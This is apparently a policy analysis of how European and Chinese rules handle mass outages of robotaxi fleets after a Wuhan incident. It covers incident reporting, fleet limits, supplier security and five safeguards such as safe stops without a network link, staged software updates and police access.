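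Incident reports have a similar gap. In May, SAE International proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. This is sensible for small faults, since regulators could otherwise receive too many reports of hesitant braking. But after a mass outage, a company could argue that the event happened once and that police reported no injuries, while an authority could answer that stopped cars on a fast road might easily have killed someone. The guidance would be clearer if it treated simultaneous stops as a separate category.

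The regulation's requirement on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic comes closest to covering the harm Wuhan suffered. Britain proposed a clarification on 28 April, but it concerned ordinary driving rather than a hundred cars stopped in fast lanes. Under the clarification, a car could slow down for traffic lights, use a slip road or wait to turn even if others had to adapt their speed. Neither the requirement nor the clarification is known to specify how many stopped cars, or how many minutes, would be unreasonable.

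### The European Commission

The change to the EU's series limits also predates the outage. Member states' representatives had approved the amendment on automated valet parking by 27 January, when the draft appeared in an EU register, according to *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The European Commission adopted the amendment on 3 March. On 24 March, a week before the outage, the Commission sent the Council a related change to the rules for whole vehicles, according to the cover note to its *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026).

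Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026) describes the amendment as a step from pilot projects to large-scale production. The amendment left the limit for robotaxis unchanged, and there is no sign that the European Commission kept that limit because of the Wuhan outage.

Politicians focused mainly on moving faster. In June, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders (Katanich, 2026, *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*). In October, the German trade magazine Autohaus wrote in *Autonomes Fahren in Europa* that two new initiatives were taking automated driving in Europe to a new level. Cross-border work could also make fleets safer if authorities use it to exchange incident data, because one backend may serve cars in several countries.

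At the UN meeting in Sydney, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could reveal safety problems before they cause crashes. The researchers used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators could help a regulator find a car that follows others too closely, but they would be of little use for a server fault, because the cars' driving gives no warning of it.

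### Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Poland

Britain's permit scheme for passenger services was the largest change in a European country during these months, but the government had planned it well before the outage. The Department for Transport is not known to have changed the scheme because of Wuhan. It is too early to judge the permit conditions, since there was probably no London permit by late October.

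The British papers for Sydney suggest that the government's experts know about the problem. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which must list a car before it can receive a permit, co-wrote one of them. The agency could ask applicants what their cars do without remote support long before the UN settles the matter. TfL could make an outage plan a condition of its consent, if the scheme allows it. Neither body is known to have done so. The issue has not yet arisen with the Wayve cars TfL approved, because each has a licensed driver.

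In Germany, neither the transport ministry nor the KBA is known to have commented on the outage. Germany had less need for a new rule because its 2021 law already covers cars that lose their connection. The law is weaker on failures across a fleet, but the KBA could address these through permit conditions. Momenta's test permit is not known to contain a condition on simultaneous failures. Such a condition would matter less during the Munich trial, where every car has a safety officer, than in a later service without staff on board.

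ASTRA is not known to have revised its guidance either. The next relevant Swiss decision is up to the canton or cantons where PostBus wants to run Baidu's cars by the first quarter of 2027. They have good reason to ask Baidu what caused the Wuhan outage.

Poland's two June regulations only implemented an Act that predated the outage, and neither the infrastructure ministry nor the KKPB is known to have mentioned Wuhan. The KKPB can still learn from other countries. According to Connected Automated Driving, Poland acts as a national contact point for cross-border tests, which involves recognising inspection results and organisers' declarations from abroad. The KKPB also keeps an internal register of incident reports.

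Recognising foreign paperwork saves companies from repeating checks, but a missed check can carry over too, because a Polish official may assume that a foreign colleague has already examined the backend. A short question on the form about what the other authority tested for a lost connection would prevent that. The internal register could help the KKPB notice when two companies report similar stops, but residents will not see those reports unless the KKPB publishes them.

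### Chinese suppliers

Policy on Chinese suppliers deals with security, meaning the risk that a company or a government could misuse the cars' cameras and data or stop the cars on purpose. This differs from reliability, which is about whether the cars stop by accident. The two overlap in the backend, since whoever controls it can affect every car, but even a perfectly reliable Chinese fleet could send sensitive pictures abroad.

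No known European restriction on Chinese robotaxis cites the Wuhan outage. The European Commission proposed the main European policy in this area in January 2026, before the outage. The proposal, a revised Cybersecurity Act, would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. The United States had gone further in 2025, when it banned Chinese software for automated driving and vehicle connections, starting with cars of the 2027 model year.

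Other rules, such as EU data protection law, apply regardless of a supplier's nationality. Gasgoo reports that Momenta has been preparing for European rules since 2021 by investing in data centres and local companies. The UN rules require cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life and build on an existing UN regulation.

Keeping data and servers in Europe would make an outage easier to investigate but would not prevent one. A server in Munich can still crash, and it may depend on software updates from China. An authority that wants to prevent mass outages should therefore ask about backup systems as well as where the data is stored.

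Access to information also came up in Sydney, where Britain and its certification agency discussed approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. A supplier such as Momenta would then not need a full assessment for every car model that uses its system. The paper lists possible drawbacks, including suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. Both would be serious in a mass outage, when the taxi app, the carmaker and the software company might each wait for another to explain the fault.

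China takes part in the UN work and, with Britain, acts as a link between the expert group and a new series of workshops on applying the rules, which began on 15 October. The workshops are partly for exchanging information and good practice, so they would be a natural place for Chinese officials to present the findings on Wuhan, but the officials are not known to have done so.

### Five possible safeguards

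European and Chinese rules each cover part of what a city would need in a mass outage. The table shows the rules for regular services and leaves out what individual permits may add.

| Safeguard | Required in Europe? | Required in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop without the link | Yes in Germany; under EU rules it depends on the safety concept | Yes, from July 2027 |
| Limit on fleet growth | 1,500 registrations a year per type in the EU | Only for a time, during the reported licence freeze |
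| Staged software updates | No known rule | No known rule |
| Maximum rescue time | No known rule | 15 minutes in Shanghai |
| Access for police | Yes in Switzerland, where police must be able to reach the operator | No known rule |

**A safe stop without the link** is the most useful of the five safeguards. The German law has the better rule on where the car must stop, while the Chinese standard, at least in its June version, has the better rule on remote assistance, which a car must not need in order to drive. A rule that combined them would cover both Wuhan and San Francisco. A Polish law on commercial services could do this without waiting for the UN, as long as it regulated the service and did not contradict EU rules on the vehicle.

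**Limits on fleet growth.** The EU quota is the same for a company that handles failures well as for one that handles them badly. China's reported freeze was at least a reaction to the outage, but it also stopped growth by companies whose cars had not failed. It would be more sensible to let a company expand once it has shown that its present fleet can lose the backend without blocking traffic. ASTRA's view that a much larger fleet needs a new application is the nearest European equivalent, though it is only guidance.

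**Staged software updates.** A company can send an update to a few cars first and wait before installing it on the rest. EU rules require an identification number for software relevant to approval, and this number helps investigators find out which version a car was running. The rules are not known to limit how many cars may receive an update at once. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September the UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates. These are not known to require staged updates either.

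In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers manage changes to their AI models through an audited process, so that an updated model would not need a new approval. Companies could then fix dangerous errors quickly, but a faulty update would also go through fewer outside checks before reaching the whole fleet.

**Illustration 5: a trial on 20 cars (invented numbers).** An update for 1,000 cars contains a fault that stops every car running it when a rare event occurs, on average once every 30 days. The company first installs the update on 20 cars. The chance that the event occurs during the trial is about 3% if the trial lasts one day (1 − e^(−1/30)), 21% if it lasts a week and 95% if it lasts 90 days. If it occurs during the trial, the 20 cars stop and the other 980 keep driving.

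A short trial therefore catches faults that appear at once but misses most rare ones. Waiting 90 days for every update would be unreasonable, especially for urgent repairs. A company could instead keep part of its fleet on the older version for longer, so that a hidden fault in the update cannot stop every car. None of these measures protects against the failure of a server that all versions use.

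Shanghai's 15-minute limit on rescue time lets passengers and police know the longest a rescue should take, but an operator would need a large crew to meet it in a mass outage. A European rule could set separate limits for answering a passenger's call and for reaching the car, and give priority to cars on fast roads. An operator whose cars leave the lane by themselves would need far fewer rescuers, so the rule would give operators a reason to solve the more important problem of stopped cars blocking the lane.

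The Swiss duty to be reachable by police is a good start, but California's rule is more precise because it sets a 30-second limit for connecting emergency crews to a person.

Police may also need to move a car when nobody answers. The UN guidance discussed in April covers instructions from what it calls road safety agents, such as an order to pull over or get out of the way. Manufacturers may meet the requirement partly through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. Remote intervention would not work if the operator's servers had failed. An officer could drive only if the car had controls. Under the European Commission's rules, a car with a driver's seat may switch to manual mode while it is stationary. If the car had no steering wheel, police would need another way to move it that did not depend on the operator's servers.
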